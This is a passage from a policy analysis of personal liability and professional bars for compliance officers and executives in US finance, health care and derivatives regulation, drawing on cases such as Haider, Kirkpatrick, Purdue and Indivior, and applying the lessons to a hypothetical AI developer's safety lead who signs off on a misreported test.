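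MoneyGram's later record also suggests that its problems were not all due to Haider. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, notes that the company agreed to a comprehensive anti-fraud programme in 2009, the year after he left, and paid $125 million in 2018 to settle allegations that it had failed to implement the programme.

An AI developer might give its safety lead the authority to stop a release, and the product team might then object. Haider's case suggests that a regulator would hold the safety lead personally responsible for not using that authority, even if everybody in the company knew that using it would be very difficult. In *Haider Settlement* (2017), the compliance lawyer Patty Tehrani asked what liability managers face when they reject a compliance recommendation, and whether compliance officers were the right audience for the government's message. There is some precedent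 for holding more senior people responsible. Crowell & Moring describe a 2016 case in which the chief executive of a Miami brokerage paid $50,000 because the regulator considered him ultimately responsible for the firm's anti-money-laundering programme.

### When the SEC charges compliance officers

That regulator was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets and has tried to explain when it will charge a compliance officer personally. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2015), the SEC's enforcement director at the time, Andrew Ceresney, named three situations in a November 2015 speech: the officer has taken part in misconduct unrelated to the compliance function, has tried to obstruct or mislead SEC staff, or has shown a "wholesale failure" to carry out their responsibilities.

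A later director, Gurbir Grewal, repeated the list in October 2023. Bandy, DiCanio and colleagues (2023) report in *SEC Enforcement Division Director Clarifies Approach to Compliance Officer Liability* that he called such cases "exceedingly rare". He said the SEC had no interest in pursuing people who act reasonably or in good faith and, according to *Chief Compliance Officers in the Spotlight* (2023), that it does not second-guess good-faith judgements made after reasonable inquiry and analysis.

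Few people object to charging a compliance officer who joins in a fraud or misleads the regulator. Charging one for wholesale failure is more contentious because failure is a matter of degree. Most compliance officers have missed something, and once a fraud is exposed, it is easy to see which warnings they should have taken more seriously.

### Jeffrey Kirkpatrick and the meaning of wholesale failure

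Jeffrey Kirkpatrick was a principal and the chief compliance officer of Hamilton Investment Counsel, a small Georgia firm that managed about $196 million. The SEC accused his business partner, Eric Hollifield, of taking at least $1.7 million from clients and spending it on himself, including on a home, according to The DI Wire's *FINRA Fines and Suspends Former LPL-Affiliated Compliance Officer*. No regulator suggested that Kirkpatrick knew about this.

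The SEC's *In the Matter of Hamilton Investment Counsel, LLC and Jeffrey Kirkpatrick* (2022) describes a long series of warnings to Kirkpatrick about Hollifield's outside businesses, which the firm's own rules required Hollifield to disclose. Kirkpatrick heard about one of the businesses in February 2020 and told Hollifield to fill in the disclosure form, but did not make him do it. In August he learned that the brokerage the firm used had flagged transfers of client assets to that business. In September he learned that Hollifield had taken steps to avoid the brokerage's compliance checks, and in November that Hollifield was running another business from the firm's address. Kirkpatrick did not report the matter to the brokerage until June 2021. The brokerage then stopped working with the firm.

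The SEC found that he had "willfully" aided and abetted the firm's failure to implement proper compliance policies. In this context, "willfully" means only that he knew what he was doing; it does not require that he knew he was breaking a rule. He paid $15,000 and the firm paid $150,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. He may not act in a supervisory or compliance role at a broker, investment adviser or similar firm. The bar has no end date, although news reports called it a five-year ban. He may apply to return after five years, but he needs approval.

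Hester Peirce, one of the SEC's commissioners, had often warned against charging compliance officers too readily, but she supported this case. In *Chief Compliance Officer Liability* (2022), she tested it against a framework that the New York City Bar Association, a lawyers' organisation, had proposed the year before. The framework begins by asking whether a charge would serve the SEC's regulatory goals. Peirce thought so, because Kirkpatrick knew about the weaknesses and, as a principal, had the power to fix them. It then asks several questions to establish whether there was a wholesale failure:

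- Did the officer fail to make a good-faith effort?
- Did the failure concern a central part of a well-run compliance programme?
- Did it persist, or did the officer have several chances to correct it?
- Did it relate to a specific obligation under the law or the firm's programme?
- Had the SEC issued rules or guidance on the subject?
- Did anything make the conduct more serious?

Peirce's answers are strongest on persistence, since the warnings continued for more than a year, and on the flagged transfers, which she treated as the aggravating factor. Her answer on good faith is less convincing. She pointed out that Kirkpatrick had the knowledge and authority to act, but that doesn't show that he made no honest effort, and according to the SEC's own order, he told Hollifield to fill in the form. The SEC wrote repeatedly that his steps were not "sufficient" and never used the phrase "wholesale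 failure". Peirce herself wrote that the order could have given more detail about the warnings' contents, and that reading it might arouse the fear of unjustified liability that she wanted to avoid.

In a later case, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found that Kirkpatrick had signed a form in July 2020 to send $1 million of his customers' money to a third party at Hollifield's request. He attested that he had confirmed the details with the customers by phone or in person, but he had not. FINRA fined him $10,000 and suspended him for four months. The SEC's case would have been much easier to defend if its order had included this. The facts the SEC published show only that he was slow and ineffective in dealing with one serious problem, and it is debatable whether that amounts to a wholesale failure.

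### Do these cases drive good people out of compliance?

Peirce worries that fear of liability for other people's mistakes will deter excellent candidates from compliance work. This is a strong argument against such cases only if several things are true.

One concern is that competent officers cannot tell what will get them charged. The SEC's thin account of Kirkpatrick's case supports this, as does the vagueness of "wholesale failure". But cases are rare. The law firm Steptoe observed in 2017 that FinCEN had not brought many actions against individuals since Haider's penalty, and that FinCEN's recent action against Western Union, a similar company, had not led to individual liability. Haider and Kirkpatrick had also received repeated, specific warnings, so their cases give little reason to think that one honest mistake is enough to get an officer charged.

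The argument also assumes that compliance officers have to answer for things they do not control. The New York City Bar says this of the profession in general, and it is often true, but it is less true of Kirkpatrick, who helped run his firm, and Haider, who could close the outlets.

A charge must also be serious enough to affect people's careers. The fines are usually too small to do that. Before Haider's case, FINRA had settled with anti-money-laundering officers at two large financial firms for $25,000 each, while the firms paid $8 million and $17 million. The damage to someone's reputation can be enough, though. Lofchie, a securities lawyer, thinks any personal charge is likely to end a compliance officer's career. Haider claimed that the government had told the media about its investigation and that his employer fired him as a result, so the harm may begin long before anyone has proved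 anything.

Finally, the argument requires that good people leave or refuse the job because of the risk, and that their replacements are worse. Lofchie finds it obvious that the risk isn't worth taking for someone who has comparable offers or can do the work without the title. The survey evidence is much less specific. *Recent SEC Charges Suggest CCOs Have Target on Their Backs* (Rubin and Pollet, 2022) cites surveys by the National Society of Compliance Professionals in which 72% of compliance professionals were concerned that regulators had expanded their role, but people can have that concern and stay in the job. The society also represents the people it surveyed, who have an interest in less liability, and a survey of current compliance staff misses anyone who has already left or never applied. Better evidence would compare resignations, vacancies and new recruits' experience before and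 after a prominent case.

Liability could also have the opposite effect. It might put off careless candidates more than careful ones, and a compliance chief who can point to the risk to their own career may find it easier to win arguments with the sales team. Crowell & Moring's first recommendation after the Haider settlement was that firms give compliance officers enough power to withstand pressure from sales. FinCEN's acting director claimed that holding Haider accountable would strengthen the profession, but he offered no more evidence than the critics did.

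The case for clearer rules about whom to charge is therefore stronger than the case for leaving compliance officers alone. Compliance Week's *SEC's Peirce weighs CCO enforcement case against liability framework* (2022) explains that the New York City Bar's factors are not binding. They are meant for the end of an investigation, when the SEC is deciding whether to bring charges, so they could make charges more predictable but would not reduce the harm that an investigation itself can cause. The National Society of Compliance Professionals has proposed its own framework, but the SEC had adopted neither when Peirce wrote her statement. In October 2024, according to JD Supra's *Top Regulators Speak at the New York City Bar Association's Compliance Institute*, she suggested an advisory committee to collect compliance officers' concerns about new rules.

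### The SEC's approach in 2026

The SEC has since become less interested in cases of this kind. Its enforcement division had three leaders in twelve months, but all of them emphasised fraud, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The newest is David Woodcock, whose first public speech, in May 2026, showed some tolerance for honest mistakes, according to Magee and Kernisky's *SEC's Enforcement Director Delivers First Public Remarks* (2026). *SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that Woodcock also said the fall in the number of cases was deliberate. A compliance officer in Kirkpatrick's position, who is not accused of fraud, is probably less likely to be charged now than in 2022. But these are only speeches, and the next director could take a different view. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler still expects the SEC to pursue reckless compliance failures.

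In May 2026 the SEC abolished its 1972 policy of settling only with people who agreed not to deny its allegations in public, and it will not enforce existing promises, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026). People can still settle without admitting anything. Kirkpatrick could now publicly dispute every finding against him, and the SEC would not reopen the case. His bar would remain in force, and he could not apply to return to compliance work until the end of June 2027.

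## Presumptions of unfitness in US health care and derivatives trading

The SEC's order against Jeffrey Kirkpatrick had to set out, month by month, what he knew and failed to do. A regulator has less to prove if the law treats certain events as evidence of unfitness in themselves, as some rules in US health care and derivatives trading do. A conviction, an injunction or a senior post at a convicted company can put someone's career in doubt, and it is then largely up to them to show why they should be allowed to continue.

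### How a rebuttable presumption works

Under a rebuttable presumption, the regulator has to prove a trigger fact, and a second fact is then presumed unless the affected person rebuts it. In the AI example, the trigger might be a finding that the developer misreported the test, together with the signature on the report, and the presumed fact would be that the signatory is unfit to run safety. The trigger needs to make the presumed fact reasonably likely, or the presumption just bars people without evidence.

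Presumptions differ in what the person has to do to rebut them. Under a burden of production, the person only has to put forward some evidence, such as an email in which they questioned the test result. The presumption then no longer applies, and the regulator has to prove unfitness without it. Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives most presumptions in US federal civil cases this weaker effect. Under a burden of persuasion, the person has to convince the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. An unanswered email that the signatory may never have followed up could easily satisfy the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion. The UK's repealed presumption of responsibility put the burden of persuasion on managers.

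An automatic bar, such as statutory disqualification from the US brokerage industry, applies without any initial judgement about the person. With open discretion, the regulator weighs whatever it considers relevant, and no event determines its starting position. A presumption is a compromise between the two. People can know in advance what will count against them, but can still argue that their case is unusual. In practice the categories overlap, because a regulator with open discretion can announce that it will normally bar people after certain events, as the US health department has done.

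### Exclusion from federal health programmes

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can exclude people and companies from federal health programmes such as Medicare, which mainly insures older people, and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. The programmes then do not pay for anything the excluded person provides, orders or prescribes. The person can still legally work in health care, but few employers can do without the programmes' money. Mondaq's *Circuit Affirms Exclusion from Federal Health Care Programs* describes it as nearly impossible for an excluded executive to do any work that might involve Medicare or Medicaid payments.

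The law, reproduced in full in the Social Security Administration's *Exclusion of Certain Individuals and Entities from Participation in Medicare and State*, requires exclusion after four kinds of conviction: crimes related to services under Medicare or a state health programme, abuse or neglect of patients, felony health care fraud, and felonies involving controlled drugs. Exclusion lasts at least five years after a first conviction and at least ten after a second, and is permanent after a third. HHS can waive some of these exclusions for a community's only doctor or only source of an essential specialised service, if a programme's administrator asks it to.

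Another 17 grounds are permissive, so OIG may exclude the person but doesn't have to. They include misdemeanour convictions relating to fraud, the loss of a professional licence, false statements in an application to join a programme, and default on a student loan for health education. For the misdemeanours, exclusion lasts three years unless aggravating or mitigating circumstances justify a longer or shorter period.

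One permissive ground, section 1128(b)(7), lets OIG exclude someone for fraud or kickbacks without a conviction. That person is entitled to a hearing before the exclusion takes effect, unless patients' health or safety requires OIG to act sooner. The law does not guarantee an advance hearing to people excluded on other grounds.

Exclusion does not end automatically when the minimum period is over. The person has to apply, and OIG can readmit them only if no ground for exclusion remains and there are "reasonable assurances" that the conduct has not recurred and will not recur. The applicant therefore has to give OIG a reason to trust them, whatever the burden was when they were excluded.

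### Officers of a sanctioned company

Under section 1128(b)(15), if a company has been convicted of certain offences or is excluded, OIG can also exclude its owners, officers and managing employees. It can exclude owners only if they knew or should have known about the conduct, but it can exclude officers and managing employees because of their position alone. A managing employee is anyone who exercises operational or managerial control over the company or runs it from day to day, which could easily include a head of compliance. The person's exclusion lasts as long as the company's, according to *Exclusion Authorities*, an archived list of the grounds for exclusion.

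OIG does not intend to exclude everybody it could. Under HHS OIG's *Guidance for Implementing Permissive Exclusion Authority Under Section 1128(b)(15)* (2010), it presumes that an officer or managing employee should be out of the programmes if there is evidence that they knew or should have known about the misconduct. Significant factors on the other side can overcome this presumption. Without such evidence of knowledge, OIG decides by weighing a list of factors:

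- how serious and widespread the misconduct was, and whether headquarters directed it or a single field employee broke company policy
- whether it happened within the person's chain of command
- whether they tried to stop it, and whether they did so before they had reason to know of an investigation
- whether they reported it to the authorities and cooperated with investigators
- the company's size, structure and previous violations

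It may also count in someone's favour that the misconduct was impossible to prevent, or that they could not prevent it despite taking "extraordinary care". Extraordinary care is a higher standard than the reasonable steps that UK regulators expect senior managers to take.

The presumption is less harsh than it sounds, because it applies only if OIG has evidence of personal fault. The UK's version, by contrast, would have presumed that a manager was at fault if a breach occurred in their area. An officer who convinces OIG that they neither knew nor should have known about the misconduct is not subject to the presumption, so it mainly affects people who were at fault and think exclusion is too severe.

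It gives them little protection, however. OIG applies the presumption itself, can change the guidance at any time, and is not bound by it. No judge, inside or outside the department, can review its decision to use the power. An officer can presumably dispute whether the company was sanctioned or whether they held the post, but on everything else they have to persuade OIG, the office seeking to exclude them.

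The law may also have a gap. It covers a person who "is" an officer or managing employee of the sanctioned company, so on a literal reading it does not cover someone who resigns in time. A law for AI developers with the same wording might not cover the signatory in the AI example, who had already left for a rival.

HHS OIG issued separate criteria in 2016 for fraud and kickback cases under section 1128(b)(7). Under these criteria, OIG presumes that anyone who has defrauded a federal health programme should be excluded for some period, although the person can rebut this presumption in certain situations. Epstein Becker Green's *OIG Issues New Guidance on Its Evaluation Process and Non-Binding Criteria* explains that OIG places each case on a spectrum of risk and excludes only in the highest-risk cases. Instead of excluding a company, OIG often accepts a corporate integrity agreement, in which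 the company takes on compliance obligations.

According to FDA Law Blog's *HHS OIG Revises Factors Used to Evaluate Whether to Exclude*, obstructing the investigation raises the assessed risk, as does misconduct that endangered patients, caused large losses or was led by managers. Investigating internally and disclosing the results lowers it. Having a compliance programme makes no difference, which seems right because MoneyGram also had one.

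A company can rebut this presumption in ways its employees can't, for example by changing owners or starting new compliance initiatives. It also gets credit for disciplining the individuals responsible. This could encourage a company to discipline the real culprits or to scapegoat someone else, and OIG would have to work out which it had done.

### The Purdue executives

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to fraudulently misbranding OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Employees had promoted it as less addictive and less open to abuse than other pain medicines. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser form of the offence. According to *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2009), an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the litigation that followed, Michael Friedman had been president and chief executive, Paul Goldenheim had been chief scientific officer,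 and Howard Udell was the chief legal officer.

They could be convicted even if they had not known about the fraud. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive commits a misdemeanour if the company breaks federal food and drug law and the executive failed to prevent or promptly correct the violation despite having the responsibility and authority to do so. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1943 in a case about misbranded drugs, and again in 1975 in a case about rats in a food warehouse. The three men admitted that they had this authority. Each received a $5,000 fine, 400 hours of community service and three years' probation, and together they had to give up about $34.5 million of their pay.

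Several months later OIG decided to exclude them for 20 years. It based this on their own convictions, not the posts they held, so it did not need section 1128(b)(15). It cut the period to 15 years because they had helped the authorities combat OxyContin abuse. The department's appeals board cut it to 12 because it found no evidence in the record that the misbranding had harmed patients.

The executives then sued and lost. The main dispute on appeal was whether their offence was a "misdemeanor relating to fraud". They argued that it was not, because fraud requires intent and their offence did not. In the D.C. Circuit's *Michael Friedman, et al. v. Kathleen Sebelius* (2012), the majority looked at the facts behind the convictions instead of the legal definition of the offence. It found that the offence was related to fraud because the executives had failed to stop fraud that Purdue committed.

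The executives also argued that ending someone's career over an offence that requires no guilty knowledge raised a serious constitutional problem. The court replied that exclusion is not a criminal punishment, and that the government may refuse to deal with senior officers who could have prevented a fraud against it and didn't. This reasoning works well when the government is the customer. A regulator that barred a safety lead from every AI developer, including those that sell nothing to the government, would need another justification, most likely the danger to the public.

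The executives had more success challenging the length of their exclusion. Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion* (2012) reports that HHS had never excluded anyone for more than ten years over a misdemeanour, and that the appeals board had never approved more than four. HHS pointed to other long exclusions, but Fleder's *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (2012) explains that those cases involved mandatory exclusion, a felony, or Medicare fraud that led to prison. The court held that the 12-year period was arbitrary and capricious because HHS had not explained why it departed from its own practice. It sent the matter back without saying whether a better explanation could justify 12 years.

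The three judges split differently on the two issues. Chief Judge Sentelle would have upheld the 12-year exclusions. Judge Williams agreed that HHS had to explain their length, but thought it had also failed to justify treating the executives as excludable.

I think the majority was right to ask for separate reasons. Being in charge during a fraud may be a good reason to bar somebody for a while, but it doesn't show how long they will remain a risk.

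The case also made guilty pleas riskier. Lawyers had traditionally expected this misdemeanour to bring a small fine and perhaps probation. Fleder points out that several agencies can each exclude people, so defendants may not be able to settle all the consequences in a single deal, and more of them may choose to go to trial.

The chief lawyer's position worried other company lawyers. Writing for their professional association in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Association of Corporate Counsel in Support of Plaintiffs/Appellants*, Hackett and Sarwal stressed that nobody had accused Udell of personal misconduct. They shared Peirce's worry that the risk of losing their careers over events beyond their control would deter good candidates. The objection is stronger here than in the MoneyGram case, because Haider had received detailed warnings, whereas the Purdue executives' offence required no warning.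 But the executives had admitted that they had the power to prevent the fraud, which weakens the claim that it was beyond their control.

The brief also warned that executives would avoid learning about problems because the government could later use that knowledge against them. This argument is less convincing, because if the rule applies regardless of what an executive knew, staying ignorant gains the executive nothing and loses the chance to fix the problem.

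### Indivior's safety data

A more recent case is closer to the AI example because it began with misreported safety data. The drug company Indivior wanted Massachusetts's Medicaid programme to favour Suboxone Film, an opioid addiction treatment in individually wrapped strips. It hoped to show that children were less likely to take the film by accident than its two older tablets, but its data suggested that one of the tablets, Subutex, was the safest. Employees added the two tablets' child-exposure rates together, compared the total with the film's rate, and sent the programme a chart that made the film look best. The programme later put the film on its list of preferred drugs.

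Timothy Baxter, the global medical director, did not prepare or send the chart. Prosecutors charged him in 2020 as a responsible corporate officer, and he pleaded guilty to the same kind of misdemeanour as the Purdue executives. HHS then excluded him for five years, treating the exclusion as mandatory because his crime related to the delivery of a drug under a state health programme. In the Fourth Circuit's *Timothy Baxter v. Robert Kennedy, Jr* (2025), three judges unanimously agreed that it was mandatory. Like the court in the Purdue case, they looked at what had actually happened, and they interpreted the law without deferring to HHS.

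Baxter could not have shortened his five-year exclusion by showing that he had supervised his staff carefully, because the exclusion was automatic and not a presumption he could rebut. Even so, it was less than half as long as the exclusion HHS had wanted for the Purdue executives under its discretionary power. Automatic bars are crude, but discretion can produce harsher results, especially when the regulator does not have to follow its own precedents closely.

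### Derivatives trading

Firms and individuals who handle customers' business in US futures and swaps markets generally must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Sections 8a(2) and 8a(3) of the Commodity Exchange Act list the events that can disqualify them.

Section 8a(2) lists the more serious events. They include a revoked registration, a court injunction against fraudulent activity, and, within the ten years before the application, a felony conviction for fraud or theft or an agency's finding that the person broke financial law through fraud. The CFTC can refuse an application on these grounds without holding a hearing beforehand.

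Section 8a(3) is broader, and the CFTC must offer a hearing before refusing anyone under it. It covers older felonies, misdemeanours involving fraud, false statements in an application, failing to supervise someone who then breaks the rules, and "other good cause". Supervisors have a defence if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and they carried out their own part of those procedures without reason to think that others were ignoring theirs. A safety lead could more realistically meet this standard than OIG's "extraordinary care".

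A proven disqualification creates a presumption that the applicant is unfit. To rebut it, the applicant has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities, that registering them would not pose a substantial risk to the public. The CFTC's rules allow evidence that the original wrongdoing was less serious than it looks, that the applicant has since reformed, or that supervision would catch any new wrongdoing and protect the public from it. Evidence about supervision can support a registration with conditions.

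Suppose an applicant was convicted eight years ago of stealing from clients. Eight years without another offence would be weak evidence of reform if they had spent the time in a job with no access to money. Their case would be stronger if they had repaid the clients and since handled other people's money honestly, and if a firm had agreed to check their accounts. A barred safety lead might also struggle to prove reform, since the best evidence would come from the kind of work that the bar prevents.

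Chief compliance officers face a stricter rule. Nobody who is subject to disqualification under either section may hold that post at a swap dealer or at a futures broker that holds customers' money, and the rule contains no express exception for people who have reformed. An event that a trader might overcome with good evidence can therefore bar someone from a control function.

### How sure should a regulator be?

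Whether a presumption is worth having depends partly on which mistake is worse. Let C be the cost of wrongly barring a fit person, H the cost of wrongly admitting an unfit one, and p the probability that the person is unfit, given the evidence. Barring them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if they are fit. Admitting them has an expected cost of p × H. Barring is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

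p > C / (C + H)

If admitting an unfit person is as bad as barring a fit one, the regulator should bar anyone who is more likely than not to be unfit. If it is four times as bad, the regulator should bar anyone with more than a 20% chance of being unfit.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 former safety leads apply for new posts after their employers misreported tests. Thirty are unfit and 70 are fit, and H is four times C. Good records show whether 40 of them are fit. There is no useful evidence about the other 60, of whom 18 are unfit and 42 are fit. The burden of proof decides all 60 of these cases and none of the other 40. The table shows the outcomes for these 60, and what the outcomes would be if better record-keeping had left only ten people without useful evidence. Costs are in multiples of C.

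| People without useful evidence | Regulator must prove unfitness | Applicant must prove fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Admits 18 unfit people; cost 72 | Bars 42 fit people; cost 42 |
| 10 | Admits 3 unfit people; cost 12 | Bars 7 fit people; cost 7 |

The presumption reduces the total loss by 30 when 60 people lack evidence, but by only 5 when ten do. It is better only because of the assumption about H. If the two mistakes were equally bad, putting the burden on the 60 applicants would produce a loss of 42, compared with 18 if the regulator had to prove its case. The two rules produce equal losses when H is about 2.3 times C, because the threshold then equals the share of applicants who are unfit, 30%.

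A presumption of unfitness can also bring out evidence that would otherwise stay hidden. If half of the 42 fit applicants found convincing proof of their fitness in their files, and none of the unfit applicants could, the number of fit applicants wrongly excluded would fall from 42 to 21. But a safety lead's former employer would probably hold the test logs and internal messages, and might not want to share them. Someone who left after a dispute about safety could then find it harder to prove their fitness than someone who left on good terms. A fair presumption would need to give applicants access to those records.

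H should include only the extra harm an unfit safety lead would do compared with the likely replacement, because somebody else will fill the post. The possibility that an unfit safety lead could contribute to a catastrophe therefore does not by itself make H enormous or justify a threshold close to zero. If experienced candidates are scarce, the replacement may be worse, and wrongly barring a fit person also does more harm.

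The choice of trigger matters as much as the sizes of H and C. If only 10% of the people who worked at a sanctioned developer were unfit, a presumption against all of them would bar nine fit people for each unfit one, and with H at four times C it would do more harm than good. Evidence that a particular person knew the true test result could raise the probability that they were unfit far above the threshold. OIG's 2010 guidance follows roughly this logic by reserving its presumption for people who knew or should have known of the misconduct.

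## Publishing findings: US broker records and UK regulatory notices

In the US, much of the evidence about stockbrokers' past conduct is on a free public website called BrokerCheck, including unproven customer complaints. In the UK, the FCA normally names an individual only once it has decided to act against them. The American approach warns the next employer sooner, but it also exposes more people who did nothing wrong.

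### What BrokerCheck shows

FINRA, the industry body that suspended Jeffrey Kirkpatrick, runs BrokerCheck, which uses data from forms that brokers, their firms and regulators file in a central registration database. A firm files Form U4 to register someone and Form U5 when that person leaves. According to FINRA's *About BrokerCheck*, a report lists a broker's jobs over the past ten years, including those outside finance, as well as qualifications, customer disputes, disciplinary events and certain criminal and financial matters. The broker can add a comment.

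A record stays public for ten years after the broker's registration ends. After that, it stays public only if it includes something serious, such as a final regulatory action, a conviction or a customer's successful claim over sales practices. FINRA extended the period from two years to ten so that investors could look up former brokers who had moved to other parts of finance or into other positions of trust. FINRA said some of them had gone on to commit fraud in their new jobs.

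Under its disclosure rule, FINRA withholds from the public the reason an employer gave on Form U5 for someone's departure, notices that a firm was reviewing someone's conduct internally, and investigations that the authority conducting them later withdrew. A brokerage that hires the person has to read their last Form U5, so it learns more than the public does.

Brokers can dispute the accuracy of an entry, but if a former employer filed it, FINRA accepts that employer's word on whether it is correct. If the employer no longer exists, the entry normally stays. The broker cannot appeal. A similar rule would be hard on a safety lead who left an AI developer after an argument about a release, because the developer would both write the entry and decide whether it was accurate.

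### Coming back after a disqualification

BrokerCheck provides information about brokers but does not stop anyone from hiring them. A person subject to statutory disqualification, however, generally may not work for a FINRA member firm in any capacity without approval, although FINRA does not always require an application when the disqualification rests only on certain findings. This exclusion is much broader than a function-specific bar like Steven Smith's. Disqualifying events include any felony conviction in the past ten years, a court injunction of any age over securities business, a bar by the SEC or another regulator, certain false statements to regulators, and a finding that the person failed to supervise someone who broke the rules.

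A disqualified person cannot apply for approval alone. A firm has to sponsor them by filing Form MC-400, which costs $5,000 and describes the proposed job and how the firm would supervise them. A firm that already employs the person must apply or dismiss them to remain eligible for FINRA membership. It may be able to keep them on under an interim supervision plan while FINRA considers the application, unless the disqualifying event was a bar, suspension or similar sanction.

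The central question is whether letting the person in would be inconsistent with the public interest and the protection of investors. FINRA staff consider how serious the event was, how long ago it happened, any misconduct since, and the records of the firm and the proposed supervisor. Almost every approval comes with a strict supervision plan, which for someone who sells to the public usually means an experienced supervisor in the same office. If the staff recommend refusal, the firm can have a hearing before a FINRA committee for another $2,500, and can appeal to the SEC if it loses. The SEC also reviews approvals before they take effect.

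Under sponsorship, a firm and a named supervisor must take responsibility for the barred person, which gives the regulator an assurance that the person's own promises cannot. This would be harder to arrange for a safety lead. A broker's supervisor understands the work, but the head of a control function may have nobody above them who could check theirs. A barred safety lead might only realistically be able to return in a more junior safety post.

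### What happens to advisers with a record

BrokerCheck has also given researchers unusually good data on what happens to people after misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru followed about 1.2 million US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). They counted six of the 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including settled customer disputes, regulatory and criminal findings, and departures after allegations. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. In the 2016 version of the study, they reported that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm at the same time.

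*The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) reports annual job turnover of 48% for advisers with recent misconduct and 19% for other advisers. Roughly half of those who lost their jobs after misconduct were working in the industry again within a year (44% in the 2016 version). About three quarters of all advisers who committed misconduct were still in the industry the following year.

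Advisers with misconduct records who changed jobs were out of work for longer than others who did so, and moved to less reputable firms where they earned about 10% less. Those firms also employed more people with records and were less likely to dismiss them for new misconduct. Because people who switch jobs might not be typical, the researchers also looked at firms that had closed, where every adviser needed a new job, and found much the same results.

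Public records do not prevent this partly because many clients never look at them.

Advisers also have considerable bargaining power with employers, because much of the money they manage follows them when they switch firms, according to earlier research cited in *Misconduct and market implications* (2026). Safety leads bring no clients, but experienced leads may be scarce, and a developer that sees safety work as an obstacle might prefer someone who has been lenient about test results.

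Leaving punishment to employers also makes it uneven. Matvos and Seru report that after misconduct, women were nine percentage points more likely than men to lose their jobs, although the women's misconduct cost firms less on average. Half of the men who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry, compared with a third of the women. A regulator with published criteria might treat people more equally, but the study does not test that.

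Publicity may have more effect on firms. The 2016 version of the study listed the 20 firms with the highest rates of misconduct. In *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), Egan, Matvos and Seru compared these firms with the next 20, which they had not named. Egan said in an American Economic Association interview, *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024), that the share of advisers with a record fell from about 12.3% to 11% at the named firms and hardly changed at the others.

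This is encouraging, but a firm can lower that share by getting rid of advisers with records, who may then join a firm that nobody has named. Firms with the most extreme rates also tend to move back towards the average even without publicity.

### Erasing the record

Brokers can ask arbitrators to expunge (delete) allegations by customers or employers from their records. The rules allow this for customer complaints if the claim was false, clearly erroneous or factually impossible, or if the broker was not involved. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) identified 6,660 requests filed between 2007 and 2016. Arbitrators granted 84% of those they decided on the merits.

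Arbitrators often heard only one side of a request to delete a complaint. Somebody opposed 75% of the requests that failed, but only 28% of those that succeeded. Many of the customers had already settled. The payments that the researchers could find averaged more than $200,000 in every year of the study, which suggests that some of the deleted complaints had merit.

Brokers who had won an expungement were also more likely than the average broker to engage in new misconduct. The paper puts their rate at 3.3 times the average, but this looks like an arithmetic error. The average rate was 0.70% a year and theirs was 2.3 percentage points higher, which makes it about four times the average.

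That comparison does not show that deleting a record changes what a broker does next, because brokers who ask for expungement, and those who get it, differ from other brokers. To address this, Honigsberg and Jacob used the random list of possible arbitrators that FINRA's computer generates for each case. Some arbitrators in the sample granted every request and others granted none, so a broker who happened to get a lenient list was more likely to win, for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

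The researchers estimated the effect of winning an expungement in borderline cases by comparing brokers who had lenient arbitrator lists with those who had strict ones. Brokers who won had a new allegation in 0.31 more years than those who lost, counting allegations that were later deleted. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm. But most of the increase in allegations seems to have come from further successful expungements, partly because these brokers made more requests, so the estimate may overstate how much their behaviour worsened.

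Pressure for reform grew as expungements became more common. *Investor complaints are being erased from advisor records* (Welsch, 2021) cites a count by an association of investors' lawyers, which found 59 expungements in 2015 and 545 in 2018. The count probably covers only some types of case, since Honigsberg and Jacob found an average of more than 400 successful requests a year before 2017. Investment Advisor (2022) reported that FINRA had withdrawn a plan for a special roster of arbitrators and was considering taking expungement decisions away from arbitrators.

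FINRA kept arbitration but made it stricter. Since October 2023, a broker who brings a separate case to clear their record has needed the unanimous agreement of three randomly selected arbitrators with extra training. State regulators receive notice of the request and can oppose it. The published studies use data from before this change, so they do not show whether it works.

### What the studies can say about bars

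None of these studies tests the effect of barring people from the industry. They show that most offenders stay in the industry despite public records, though a visible record makes it harder to stay. A bar would remove the people it covered, but misconduct might fall by less than the amount they had committed, because a firm that tolerates misconduct could replace them with similar people. The data also cover everyone registered with FINRA, many of whom sell to the public, and provide little evidence about compliance officers in particular.

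The figures are also a reason not to bar everyone with a record. Six years after an incident, about 3% of offenders had a new one that year. This is more than four times the average rate, but about 97% had nothing new on record that year. A record is a good reason to look closely at someone, but for most jobs it is not enough to exclude them permanently. The case for exclusion is stronger when a single further failure could do great harm, as it could for a safety lead.

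### Three notices in the UK

The FCA takes formal action against a person or firm in three steps. It first issues a warning notice, which describes the action it proposes and invites a response. After considering the response, it issues a decision notice, which describes what it has decided and tells the recipient that they can go to the Upper Tribunal. Once the Tribunal has ruled or the deadline for going there has passed, the FCA issues a final notice, which puts the action into effect.

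The FCA must publish information about decision and final notices, but not warning notices. At the warning stage it can publish a short statement, normally without naming individuals. When someone settles early, the FCA issues all three notices together in identical terms, so the public may first hear of the case when it is over. Contested cases take much longer. Jes Staley's ban took effect more than two years after the FCA decided to impose it.

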